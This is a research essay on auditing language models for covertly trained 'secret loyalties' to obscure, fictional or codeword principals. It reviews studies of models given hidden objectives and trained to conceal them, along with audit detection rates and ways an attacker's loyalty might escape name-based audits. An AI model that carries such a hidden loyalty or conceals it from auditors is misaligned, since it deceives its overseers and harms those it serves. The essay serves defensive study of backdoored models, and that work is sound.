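A simple model shows how sharply a threshold can separate strong signals from weak ones. All of the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that the scores of names without a loyalty follow a normal distribution with mean *μ₀* and standard deviation *σ₀*. The auditor standardizes each score:

*z(n) = (s(n) − μ₀)/σ₀*

If the auditor tests one name and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is *z* = 2.33. A loyalty that raises the principal's score by *δ* standard deviations will exceed it with probability

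*Φ(δ − 2.33)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. A signal of 3 gives *Φ*(0.67), or about 75%, and a signal of 1 gives *Φ*(−1.33), or about 9%. The weaker signal is a third as strong, but the audit catches it only about an eighth as often.

A longer list makes matters worse. With 500 names and a threshold of 2.33, a clean model would produce five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of *any* false alarm at 1%, the auditor has to raise the threshold:

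| Strength of the principal's signal | One name (threshold 2.33) | 25 names (threshold 3.35) | 500 names (threshold 4.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 75% | 36% | 13% |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| None, because the prompts do not evoke the loyalty | 1% | 0.04% | 0.002% |

The percentages are the chances that the principal's own name exceeds the threshold. The finance minister represented in the model as "Larkspur" is in the bottom row. Her name is on the list, but it is no more likely to be flagged than an innocent person's.

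The auditor can try to strengthen a weak signal by averaging over more templates. If the random variation came entirely from the wording of the templates, nine independent templates would raise a signal of 1 to 3. But names also differ in fame, nationality and much else, and averaging over templates does not remove those differences. If those differences account for half of the variance, even unlimited templates can only raise the signal from 1 to 1.41, which the single-name audit would catch 18% of the time.

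### Why recall on famous names does not carry over

Suppose an auditor tests the method on ten models, each loyal to a different head of state, and the method flags all ten. If these models are a random sample of models loyal to heads of state, the auditor can be 95% confident that recall for such models is at least 74%, since a lower recall would produce ten successes less than 5% of the time. The result doesn't bound recall for models loyal to deputy directors, because the auditor tested none.

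A single recall figure can also hide the difference between famous and obscure attackers. Nobody knows the actual proportions, but if half of all real attackers were famous and produced a signal of 3 in the single-name audit, and the other half were obscure and produced a signal of 1, overall recall would be about 42%. An auditor who tested only the famous half would report 75%.

Recall might not be lower for obscure principals. A famous name evokes many associations, and the loyalty may add little to them. A nearly unknown name evokes far fewer, so whatever the loyalty training attached to it could dominate the pattern and make the loyalty easier to notice. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the attacker trained the model.

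The false-alarm rate may not carry over to obscure names either. If the scores of clean but rare names have the same average as those of famous names but twice the standard deviation, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms will give about 12%. An auditor can fix this with little effort by running thousands of obscure names through a clean model and setting a separate threshold for them. Measuring recall, however, would require training models that are loyal to obscure people.

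### The auditing game

Anthropic's auditing game with four teams shows what auditors can find when they do not know what they are looking for, although it was not a name-based audit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. They first taught it that reward models have 52 strange preferences, all of them invented, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to keep quiet about the reason. The model also acted on the other five, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

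Marks and colleagues call this objective a form of sycophancy towards some entity *X*, in which the model does whatever it believes *X* would prefer. They note that *X* could be a specific person. In this game *X* was a class of software, which gains nothing from the model's behaviour, so the objective was structured like a loyalty but had no real beneficiary.

The teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this:

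| Team | Access | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The successful teams' hours are counted up to the point when they discovered that the model had learned about the invented preferences. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and read through the most active features. After almost 200, the researcher found one that was active on documents about reward-model biases. Team 2 first listed the model's strange behaviours, then put them all into one prompt and found a similar feature in eighth place. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's replies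 in the style of a private scratchpad, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models. The team was about to search the training data for that term when a search for an invented person's name turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues regard that shortcut as an artefact, because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

All three successful teams got their answer from the training data. They received about 4.5 million sequences of text, of which about 450, or one in 10,000, discussed the invented preferences. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights, and it identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Its failure therefore does not show how much the data alone mattered, but Team 3 succeeded without using the weights it had.

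The SAEs' contribution is harder to judge. Marks and colleagues later put Team 1's sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and does not use the suspect model. One of the revealing documents ranked 20th. Team 1's feature may therefore have responded simply because the sentence and the documents were both about AI misbehaviour.

SAEs did succeed in some cases where the search failed. When the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, features for reward-model biases were active, while a search based on the recipe returned only more recipes. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of these were about reward-model biases. An auditor could in principle have found those two without asking about the objective. But the researchers already knew the objective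 when they ran these tests, and they thought of examining the marker only after noticing such a feature there.

The incriminating knowledge was fictional, so nothing in the original pretraining text described these preferences. Yet after the extra training, the model could list all 52 and the SAE had features for them. This counts against the third premise of the argument for evasion, that training does not create a substitute representation that an audit would catch.

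The conditions favored the audit, though, because the SAEs had learned their dictionaries from a corpus that included the revealing documents. If a relevant term occurred once in every hundred tokens of those documents, it would occur about once in every million tokens of the whole corpus. By the rule of thumb for SAE coverage, a dictionary with a million live features would have an even chance of including a feature for that term. The SAE in the follow-up analysis had about a million features in total. The deputy director's name, at five mentions in a trillion tokens, would be 200,000 times rarer than the term. An attacker's training examples might also never state the loyalty in words, and an outside auditor might not have the data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the project, says that real cases may have no small subset of data that explains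 the fault, and it advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

### AuditBench and its two well-known parties

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the audit can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each hidden behaviour. The training text either showed the behaviour in conversations or described it in documents. The researchers then taught the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

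The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the suspect model. In most configurations it also had one further tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them captured the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The overall success rates they report include:

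| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

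The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The most useful white-box tools were steering towards the activations seen in confessions, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe activations in words. SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped with some models. In one that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

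Only two of the 14 behaviours favour an identifiable outside party. Models with the benchmark's "secret loyalty" subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Models with another behaviour, "contextual optimism", give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Eight of the 56 models therefore favour an outside party, and both parties are well known. Russia surely appears in pretraining text even more often than Luxembourg, which has millions of mentions. The benchmark has no obscure, fictional or codeword principals. Different people can fit the description "Anthropic researchers", but it includes a prominent company's name.

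Even with a name this well known, no white-box tool helped the agent discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent did better by having the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation in varied contexts supplied by the helper model. The suspect model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue. With the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

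The SAE tool was also poorly suited to detecting a loyalty that depends on context. It reported the features active on 50 fixed prompts, which mostly asked the model to reveal something about itself, for example by imagining that it was in a debugging mode. Such prompts may not activate a preference about foreign policy, however well the model represents Russia. The tool used a public dictionary for the original Llama model, which would probably have had no dedicated feature for a principal the model encountered only in later training. In the auditing game, by contrast, the SAEs' training data included the incriminating documents.

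AuditBench's success rates don't estimate the recall of a name-based audit. The researchers told the agent that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses, so the rates come with no false-alarm rate. Two of the four models loyal to Russia were among the 12 the researchers used to develop and tune their tools, so results on those two are not an independent test. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour has more diffuse origins.

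## Little-known and fictional principals

A language model may know as little about the deputy director as it does about "veltara", one of the invented principals in the LoyalLens project. But the deputy director has interests whether or not any document mentions them. If she wants regional contracts to go to her brother's firm, for example, a model that misjudges her wishes will serve her badly. An invented principal has only the interests an experimenter writes down. Experimenters accept this limitation so that the model starts with no knowledge of the principal.

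For a model to start with no knowledge of a principal, the principal's name must be absent from its training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of how models store contradictory facts, generated names for invented people and discarded any that occurred in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training corpus. It built the names of birthplaces, universities and companies from random characters. Experimenters cannot run this check on a model whose pretraining data is secret.

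A model can infer something about a principal from its name, even if the name never occurs in the corpus. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* invented the "North Birmingham Union of Industrial Pipefitters and Spanner-carriers", which Claude identified as fictional without searching the web. A model could still guess that such a union would want more work for pipefitters. The name "veltara" offers no such clue, so experiments with fictional principals can differ a good deal in how much the model has to learn from training.

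### Can a model serve someone it does not recognize?

The third premise of the argument for evasion is that training a loyalty does not create a substitute for the missing entity representation. The main objection is Kwon's argument that a loyal model must represent its principal distinctly from other actors. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues describe the existence of a specific principal as a starting point for defenders, and contrast it with misalignment that emerges by accident.

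Obscurity seems to strengthen this objection. To steer a contract to the brother's firm, a model has to learn that the deputy director and the firm are connected, and learn to detect when a decision affects the firm. It learns neither in pretraining, so somebody has to supply the information. Kwon expects the training data for a dangerous loyalty to identify the principal and present the principal's interests favourably. A model that learns from such data should end up with a new representation of the deputy director.

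An attacker has less to teach a model about a well-known principal. The commenter who invented the pipefitters' union pointed out that models already contain information about what the Chinese Communist Party wants and how a secret supporter would act, and a lot about far more obscure organizations too. Kwon accepted this and replied that the hard part is getting the model to pursue a principal's interests as a goal. An attacker who serves the deputy director would also have to teach the model about her, a step that an attacker who serves the party can skip. The commenter also described an experiment in which researchers trained a model on harmless details about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, and the model inferred whom it was supposed to imitate. Similar hints would not identify the deputy director, because the model has no information about her to connect them to.

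Kwon also expects a loyalty to need more training data than a simple backdoor, for which 250 documents were enough in an experiment on models of up to 13 billion parameters. More text about the principal would presumably give the model a stronger representation of her. But Kwon lists how much data a loyalty needs as an open empirical question.

Even if all of this is right, the objection shows only that something in the model must pick out the principal. For an auditor to find it, it must respond to the prompts used in the audit, and the auditor must be able to tell it apart from ordinary knowledge about a person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the online summary of Kwon and colleagues' paper, acknowledges that telling them apart may be difficult.

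### Loyalties that need little knowledge

The objection also assumes a form of loyalty that requires a lot of knowledge. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes three forms of loyalty, which require very different amounts of knowledge. The last two columns of this table are inferences about the deputy director, not findings.

| Form of loyalty | What the model must know | What could supply it | Would a prompt that merely names her evoke it? |
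|---|---|---|---|
| It promotes her interests | Who she is, what she wants and which decisions affect it | Training text, or documents in the prompt | Possibly |
| It obeys her more readily than other people | How to tell that she is the one giving instructions | A password, or a fact that only she knows | Not necessarily |
| It thinks too highly of her | Her name | Training text that treats the name favourably | Probably |

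In the bottom row, the deputy director benefits if a model rates any proposal with her name on it above an equally good one without it, even though the model has no information about her brother. This is closer to a habit than to a goal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that narrow loyalties of this sort, which work through a trigger and a direct statistical association, may be harder to detect. But the model is also less useful to the attacker, because the habit cannot help the deputy director when her name does not appear.

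A model that obeys her more readily than it obeys others needs to know even less about her. It only has to recognize her, because her instructions state what she wants. An auditor who asks for a briefing *about* her may see nothing unusual, because the loyalty affects how the model responds to requests *from* her.

The boundary between a habit and a goal is not sharp. In a footnote credited to a colleague, Kwon notes that a model could write out its goal and then act on it. Training would only have to instil the habit of writing that sentence. An auditor who can read the model's reasoning would have a good chance of seeing the written goal.

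A model may be able to promote the deputy director's interests without storing them. An AI agent working in her office would read her emails and tender documents and learn from them which projects are hers. The essay on schemer motivations argues that a loyal model probably needs continuing contact with its principal because the principal's interests change. The attacker would then only have to train the model to recognize her and be ready to help her. Much of the representation that an auditor hopes to find would form while the model reads the documents and be gone when it starts a new conversation. An auditor who tests the model on template sentences, without those documents, would miss that part.

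Information supplied in the prompt may influence a model less firmly than information learned in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept the facts in a marked block of the prompt as true. This worked better than simply prompting an ordinary model, but the models gave up the beliefs when a user argued against them over several turns. The beliefs were also weaker than those of 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The study tested only factual beliefs, not loyalties. But a loyal agent would have to keep the deputy director's aims in view through a long task full of other people's instructions, even if it never had to win an argument about her, so the result is some reason to expect a loyalty that relies on the prompt to be less steady.

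Researchers have also transferred favourable sentiment towards a well-known target through training data with every overt mention of it removed. Favouritism therefore does not always require text about the favoured party.

### What fine-tuning does with a new name

If an attacker does train the model on text about the deputy director, experiments on invented people give some idea of what happens inside it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model on sentences worded differently from those in its training text about that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorized text.

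They compared the model with an ideal guesser that knows how common each answer is but knows nothing about any individual. Such a guesser has an average prediction error, or loss, of

*L₀ = −Σₐ p(a)·log p(a)*

where *p(a)* is the share of people with answer *a*. If 200 employers are equally common, *L₀* is log 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

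The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was, then stayed at *L₀* for a long time, and only then began to learn about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of individuals. During the plateau, the model developed the attention circuits that connect a name with the place where an answer is due. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

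A model that an attacker tampers with already has these circuits, but they may not let it learn about a new person easily. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new individuals, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, and it had learned very little about the new ones by then. It did learn about them with more training. Mixing in text about the old individuals reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and the researchers reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention. They conclude that the disruption happens mainly in the feedforward layers, which work like a table that returns stored facts when given a name.

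This suggests that a model processes a newly learned person through the same mechanisms as everyone else, so an auditor who reads activations at the last token of the deputy director's name would be looking in the right place. The collapse might itself be a warning sign, but it got worse as the researchers added more new individuals, and an attacker who needs to add only one might cause less of it.

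The strength of the new representation depends on how much text there is. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of several existing models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, on invented biographical facts, some about subjects the models already knew and others about entirely new ones. Each subject appeared between 1 and 27 times in the training corpus. At intervals during training, the researchers identified the *knowledge circuit* for these facts, the small set of internal connections that accounts for most of the model's ability to recall them. They then measured how often the correct answer was among the circuit's ten most likely next tokens.

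Throughout training, the circuits did better on facts about familiar subjects than on facts about entirely new ones, and better on subjects that appeared more often. Ou and colleagues also found circuits using subjects of one frequency and tested them on subjects of another. The results suggested that the circuits themselves worked, and that they did badly on rare subjects because the model represented those subjects poorly. The order of learning fits this explanation, since the middle and later layers learned to extract answers before the earlier layers enriched their representation of the subject.

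This gives some support to the third premise. If the deputy director's name appears only once or twice in fine-tuning, the model may have a representation too thin for an auditor to use. But the frequency that matters here is how often the name appears in the attacker's text, which the attacker decides. A name that is almost absent from a trillion tokens of pretraining data can be the most common name in a fine-tuning set. The rarity estimates for SAE features assume a name's frequency in ordinary text, so they are of little use in such a case.

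Training documents can convince a model of a false fact without naming well-known people or institutions. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, and compared versions in which the people and institutions were real and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. The models adopted the facts equally firmly in all three cases. Consistency between documents and direct statements of the fact mattered more. The comparison covered people and institutions mentioned in the documents, not a party the model was meant to serve, so it does not show that models learn fictional principals as readily as real ones. It does suggest that an auditor with access to the training data should look for repeated, direct statements about one person, even if no impressive source is cited for them.

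None of these experiments on new names involved a loyalty or tested whether a deference probe or an SAE feature would respond to such names. The nearest evidence on that point is Anthropic's auditing game, in which SAEs had features for invented facts that the model had learned in extra training.

### From invented people to real ones

Invented people could be harder or easier to audit for than obscure real people. The few pretraining documents that mention the deputy director may have taught the model that she exists and works in procurement. If so, she is already partly familiar to the model, and Ou and colleagues' result implies that the same fine-tuning text should teach it more about her than about an invented official. Experiments with fictional principals would then make the audit look harder than it is for real ones.

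Her name could have the opposite effect. If she is called Anna Schmidt, the model already associates "Anna" and "Schmidt" with many other people, and what it learns about her has to compete with those associations. An invented word like "veltara" has few competitors, so a probe might separate it cleanly from other names but fail on a common personal name. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. An experimenter could do so by training models on identical text about a real but rarely mentioned person, an invented person with an ordinary name, and an invented word.

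When the principal is a real person, the auditor can check whether somebody has taught the model about them. Fictional principals don't need this check, because all the model's knowledge of them comes from the experiment by design. For the deputy director, the auditor can collect facts that a stranger could not guess, such as where she studied, and compare the model's loss on them with *L₀*. If the model does clearly better than the ideal guesser and the pretraining corpus contains nothing about her, somebody has taught it about her. The auditor should judge by the model's accuracy and ignore its confidence, because Zucchet and colleagues found that their model began making confident false predictions about strangers at the same time as it learned facts about the people in its training data. The check requires access to the pretraining corpus, and it will miss a loyalty trained on text that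 gave the deputy director's name but no other facts about her.

### LoyalLens

2vane's LoyalLens directly tested loyalty to fictional principals in two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. For each principal, 2vane trained a loyal model and a matched control on the same prompts and decisions. The training sets differed only in about 120 tokens in the answers, which favoured the principal in the loyal model's set and were neutral in the control's.

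2vane then ran both models on the same prompts and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which model had produced them. The probe reached a perfect AUROC (also called AUC) of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. The result held in both model families. A direction learned for one principal did not work for another, so 2vane claims only to detect particular loyalties, not loyalty in general.

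LoyalLens also tests what kind of loyalty the models have. The method presents a model with decisions that affect the principal and fits the equation

*y = α + β·m + γ·c*

Here *y* measures how strongly the model favours the principal, as a difference in log-probability between the options, and *m* appears to be the size of the principal's stake in the decision. The remaining term adjusts for another property of the decision, probably its cost. The constant *α* captures *valence*, or how much the model favours the principal regardless of the stake. The slope *β* captures whether the principal's interests are a reason for the model to act. If they are, favouritism should grow with the stake.

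In an invented example with *c* = 0, a model with *α* = 2 and *β* = 0 favours "veltara" by a factor of *e²*, or about 7.4, whether the stake is 0 or 5. A model with *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.4 shows no favouritism at a stake of 0 but favours "veltara" by the same factor at a stake of 5. 2vane compared the loyal models' coefficients with those of their controls and found valence without reason, again in both families.

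The LoyalLens models therefore like their principals, but there is no sign that they consider what would benefit those principals. Their loyalty is habit-like, so the experiment does not test Kwon's claim about models that pursue someone's interests. It is evidence against the idea that a narrow loyalty to an unknown party must be undetectable in a model's internals, because a change of about 120 tokens in favour of a principal absent from pretraining altered the model's activations even on unrelated text.

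What the altered activations represent is much less clear. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the weights act on every prompt. If *h_C(x)* is the control's activation on prompt *x*, the loyal model's is

*h_L(x) = h_C(x) + δ(x)*

Part of the shift *δ(x)* is likely to be much the same on every prompt, and a probe can learn that part. Suppose that the probe's scores vary normally within each model with standard deviation *σ*, and that the two averages differ by *Δ*. Then

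*AUROC = Φ(Δ/(σ√2))*

A difference of 2*σ* gives 0.92, and 5*σ* gives 0.9998, which rounds to 1.00. A very small shift may be enough, because the probe can search a space of more than a thousand dimensions for a direction in which prompts vary little. Almost any two fine-tuned versions of a model might be separable this way.

2vane anticipates this objection and argues that only the loyalty can explain the separation, because the training sets differ by so few tokens. The matched design rules out many other explanations, but it identifies what caused the difference without showing that the probe's direction encodes a loyalty. The two models might have been just as easy to tell apart if the 120 tokens had expressed a preference for blue over green.

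The failure to transfer between principals could mean that the direction represents a particular principal, or only that it is specific to one training run. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train two models to be loyal to the same principal, using differently worded data, and test whether a direction learned from one works on the other. It should work if it represents the principal, but not if it is specific to one training run.

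A real-world auditor would have trouble using the method even if the direction does represent the principal. Only the attacker could have a control that differs from the suspect model by 120 tokens. The auditor might have an earlier version of the model, but it would also differ in everything the developer had legitimately changed since, so a probe would separate the two models whether or not the suspect model was loyal to anyone. Because directions do not transfer, an auditor looking for loyalty to the deputy director would first have to train a model that is loyal to her, and would therefore need to suspect her already.

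2vane contrasts the perfect score with Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, which detected none of the loyalties in models from the same Qwen family when the auditors had little information. The two studies differ in more than the auditor's access, though 2vane presents access as the only thing that changed. Lamerton and Roger's principal was a famous politician, their models were trained differently, and their auditors had no matched control. As 2vane acknowledges, the measures also differ, since the audit result is a detection rate for whole models and the perfect score is an AUROC for activations.

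LoyalLens was also done very quickly. It was probably an entry in Apart Research's Secret Loyalties Hackathon, which ran over the weekend of 24 to 26 July 2026, according to *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*. More thorough studies may follow, since Lamerton and Kwon are recruiting fellows through MATS, a research mentoring programme, and their plans include applying white-box audits to models with planted loyalties.

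## Principals known to the model by a codeword

How hard it is to trace a loyalty from "Larkspur" to the famous finance minister depends on what the model has learned to connect with the codeword.

### What a codeword can stand for

If the model has learned that "Larkspur" is the finance minister, it can use everything it knows about her to judge what would help her. An auditor might then find her representation active where her usual name does not appear, for instance when the model reads "Larkspur" or weighs a decision that affects her. The auditor would need a probe for the minister and prompts that trigger the loyalty, but would not have to guess the codeword.

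Alternatively, the model may have learned only what Larkspur wants, such as a lower tax on shipping and the sale of a state bank. These are the minister's aims, but nothing in the model connects them with her, so a probe for her has nothing to detect. "Larkspur" then works much like a fictional principal whose representation comes entirely from the attacker's text. The auditor's best lead is the interests, because a model that favors both the tax cut and the sale has an odd combination of preferences, which somebody who follows national politics might recognize as the minister's.

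A codeword can also be just a trigger, in which case the model need not represent any beneficiary. An auditor could then find at most a direction that responds to the string and changes what the model does next. Researchers have studied such hidden triggers extensively, mostly by searching for an input that changes the model's behaviour.

A codeword linked only to interests may not stay that way, because a model might infer whose interests they are.

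### Inferring who is behind a label

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can identify something that its training data never names. They gave five large cities labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between each labelled city and 500 others, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

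The researchers then asked what city each label stood for, with no distances in the prompt. Across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. It gave the right answer an average probability of 57% when asked to pick a common food of the labelled city from a list that included dishes from nearby countries. GPT-4 did much better. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline. This suggests the fine-tuned models had inferred the cities during training.

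The models had a good deal of help. Every training and test prompt identified the labels as a company's codes for real cities. All five cities were famous, because the method had failed on a less prominent one, Ankara. GPT-3.5 misidentified Ankara as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

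If models confuse people the way they confuse cities, a model might take the codeword for an obscure principal to mean someone more famous. For example, a model trained on the interests of the deputy director, codenamed "Larkspur", might conclude that Larkspur is the procurement minister. A name-based audit could then flag the minister, who would be the wrong person but still a useful lead.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name could help a model store what it infers. In another task, they trained models on the outputs of two mathematical functions without naming the functions. The models identified the functions more often than the baseline but still did poorly. According to later work reviewed in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can describe a behaviour that they have only been trained to display. A model trained only to favour Larkspur's interests might therefore be able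 to state that preference, unless the attacker had also trained the model to conceal it.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model would act on an identity, rather than only infer it, using seven invented chatbots, each with its own habit. Documents stated, for example, that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, but gave no examples of its answers. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on such descriptions, the researchers prompted it as Pangolin with a question in English and checked whether it answered in German. When they repeated each description word for word 300 times, accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, which they did not consider a real improvement on the 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%.

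They also ran a harder version that more closely resembles a codeword principal. The prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and separate documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. To answer correctly, the model had to link the alias to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, just as a model loyal to Larkspur has to link the codeword to the minister and the minister to what she wants. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, succeeded 9% of the time.

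That figure is mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, accuracy in the simpler version rose with model size, and the models could not write out their reasoning during the test. A current model that can reason in writing before answering would presumably do better.

In a further experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a reward, and gave a large hidden reward for replies in German. Models that had been fine-tuned on documents about Pangolin soon found the reward, and after 500 training steps 88% of their replies were in German, while models without those documents never found it. The models that had learned to reply in German then tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot. A loyalty that an attacker reinforces in this way might likewise spread to prompts without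 the codeword, which would make it easier to notice.

### Links that run in one direction

An auditor usually starts from the minister's ordinary name, while the attacker's text may introduce her by the codeword. The order matters because a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*.

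They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In some facts the name always came first, and in others the description did. There were 30 facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of each. The researchers then asked questions in both directions:

| Order in the training text | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
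|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given Barrington's description, the model assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Expanding the training set from 3,000 documents to 40,000 did not help.

The researchers found a similar pattern in facts GPT-4 already knew. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given a parent from one of those pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. However, models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

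If the attacker's text always has the form "Larkspur is the finance minister", the model may be able to say who Larkspur is, but an auditor who asks what else people call the finance minister will probably learn nothing. Putting the minister's name in a template sentence might not activate anything about "Larkspur" either, though the experiments tested the models' answers and not their activations. Lamerton and Roger gave some of their auditors the principal's name as a hint. That hint could help much less when the loyalty is attached to a codeword, but nobody seems to have compared the two cases.

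Later work traces the problem to how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also reduced the problem by training models on both ordinary text and a reversed copy that kept names intact. They point out that trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not solve it, because most names and facts are still rare.

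*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure mathematically for a simplified model. One block of its weights stores the links from A to B and another would store the links from B to A, but training on the forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions through such remedies. It found little evidence of a single representation of each fact, and its probe results were more consistent with two separate entries. It also found that a model learns to produce A from B only if training explicitly makes it predict A.

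An auditor with access to the training data can use this last result by checking whether the minister's usual name ever comes before the codeword. If it never does, prompts containing her name are unlikely to make the model produce the codeword, and the auditor should look for text in which the codeword comes before her name.

A link that runs only from the codeword to the name also makes the model less useful to the minister. Ordinary documents use her usual name, so unless that name leads the model to "Larkspur", it could process a report on her ministry without connecting it to its principal. If the name does lead there, the auditor's template sentences should be able to evoke the loyalty too.

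The model could get around this dilemma in two ways. It could begin each task by recalling that it serves Larkspur and that Larkspur is the minister, then watch for her name. This requires only the direction it has learned, from codeword to minister, but the goal would be active even in tasks unrelated to her, which gives an auditor more chances to detect it. Or the model could know only Larkspur's interests and favour a lower shipping tax without recognizing anybody. On this reasoning, a codeword linked only to interests is the greater threat to a name-based audit, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of codeword in loyal models.

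### Whether a codeword evokes the famous party

No published experiment seems to have measured whether reading a codeword for a famous person activates the model's representation of that person. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary aliases and of the labelled cities.

Ordinary aliases do seem to converge on a shared internal representation. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched the open model Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that its knowledge of a particular entity depends on. The search found the same neuron across misspellings, acronyms and languages. Disabling the neuron made the model forget that entity specifically in 131 of 200 cases. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied how far a model's activations group mentions of the same entity, and found that a small number of dimensions in the early layers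 carried the information about which entity a mention refers to. But a model encounters familiar aliases alongside the full name, or in similar contexts, throughout pretraining. It may never have encountered "Larkspur" as a name for the minister before the attacker's text.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with labelled cities and functions on Gemma 3 12B. Instead of fine-tuning the whole model, they trained a single vector and added it to the activations at the label, which was enough for the model to answer some questions about the hidden city. A single vector at one position can therefore hold what the model needs to treat a label as a city such as Tokyo, and an auditor would look at that position.

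They compared *u* with the vector that would turn the label's activation into the real name's:

*v = h_name − h_label*

Here *h_name* is the average activation for the real name across many sentences. If training simply made the label look like the real name, *u* and *v* should point in roughly the same direction. Adding *v* did work in early layers, but the two vectors usually had a very low cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). Vectors from separate training runs did not resemble each other much either. The detailed comparisons in the plots are for functions, not cities.

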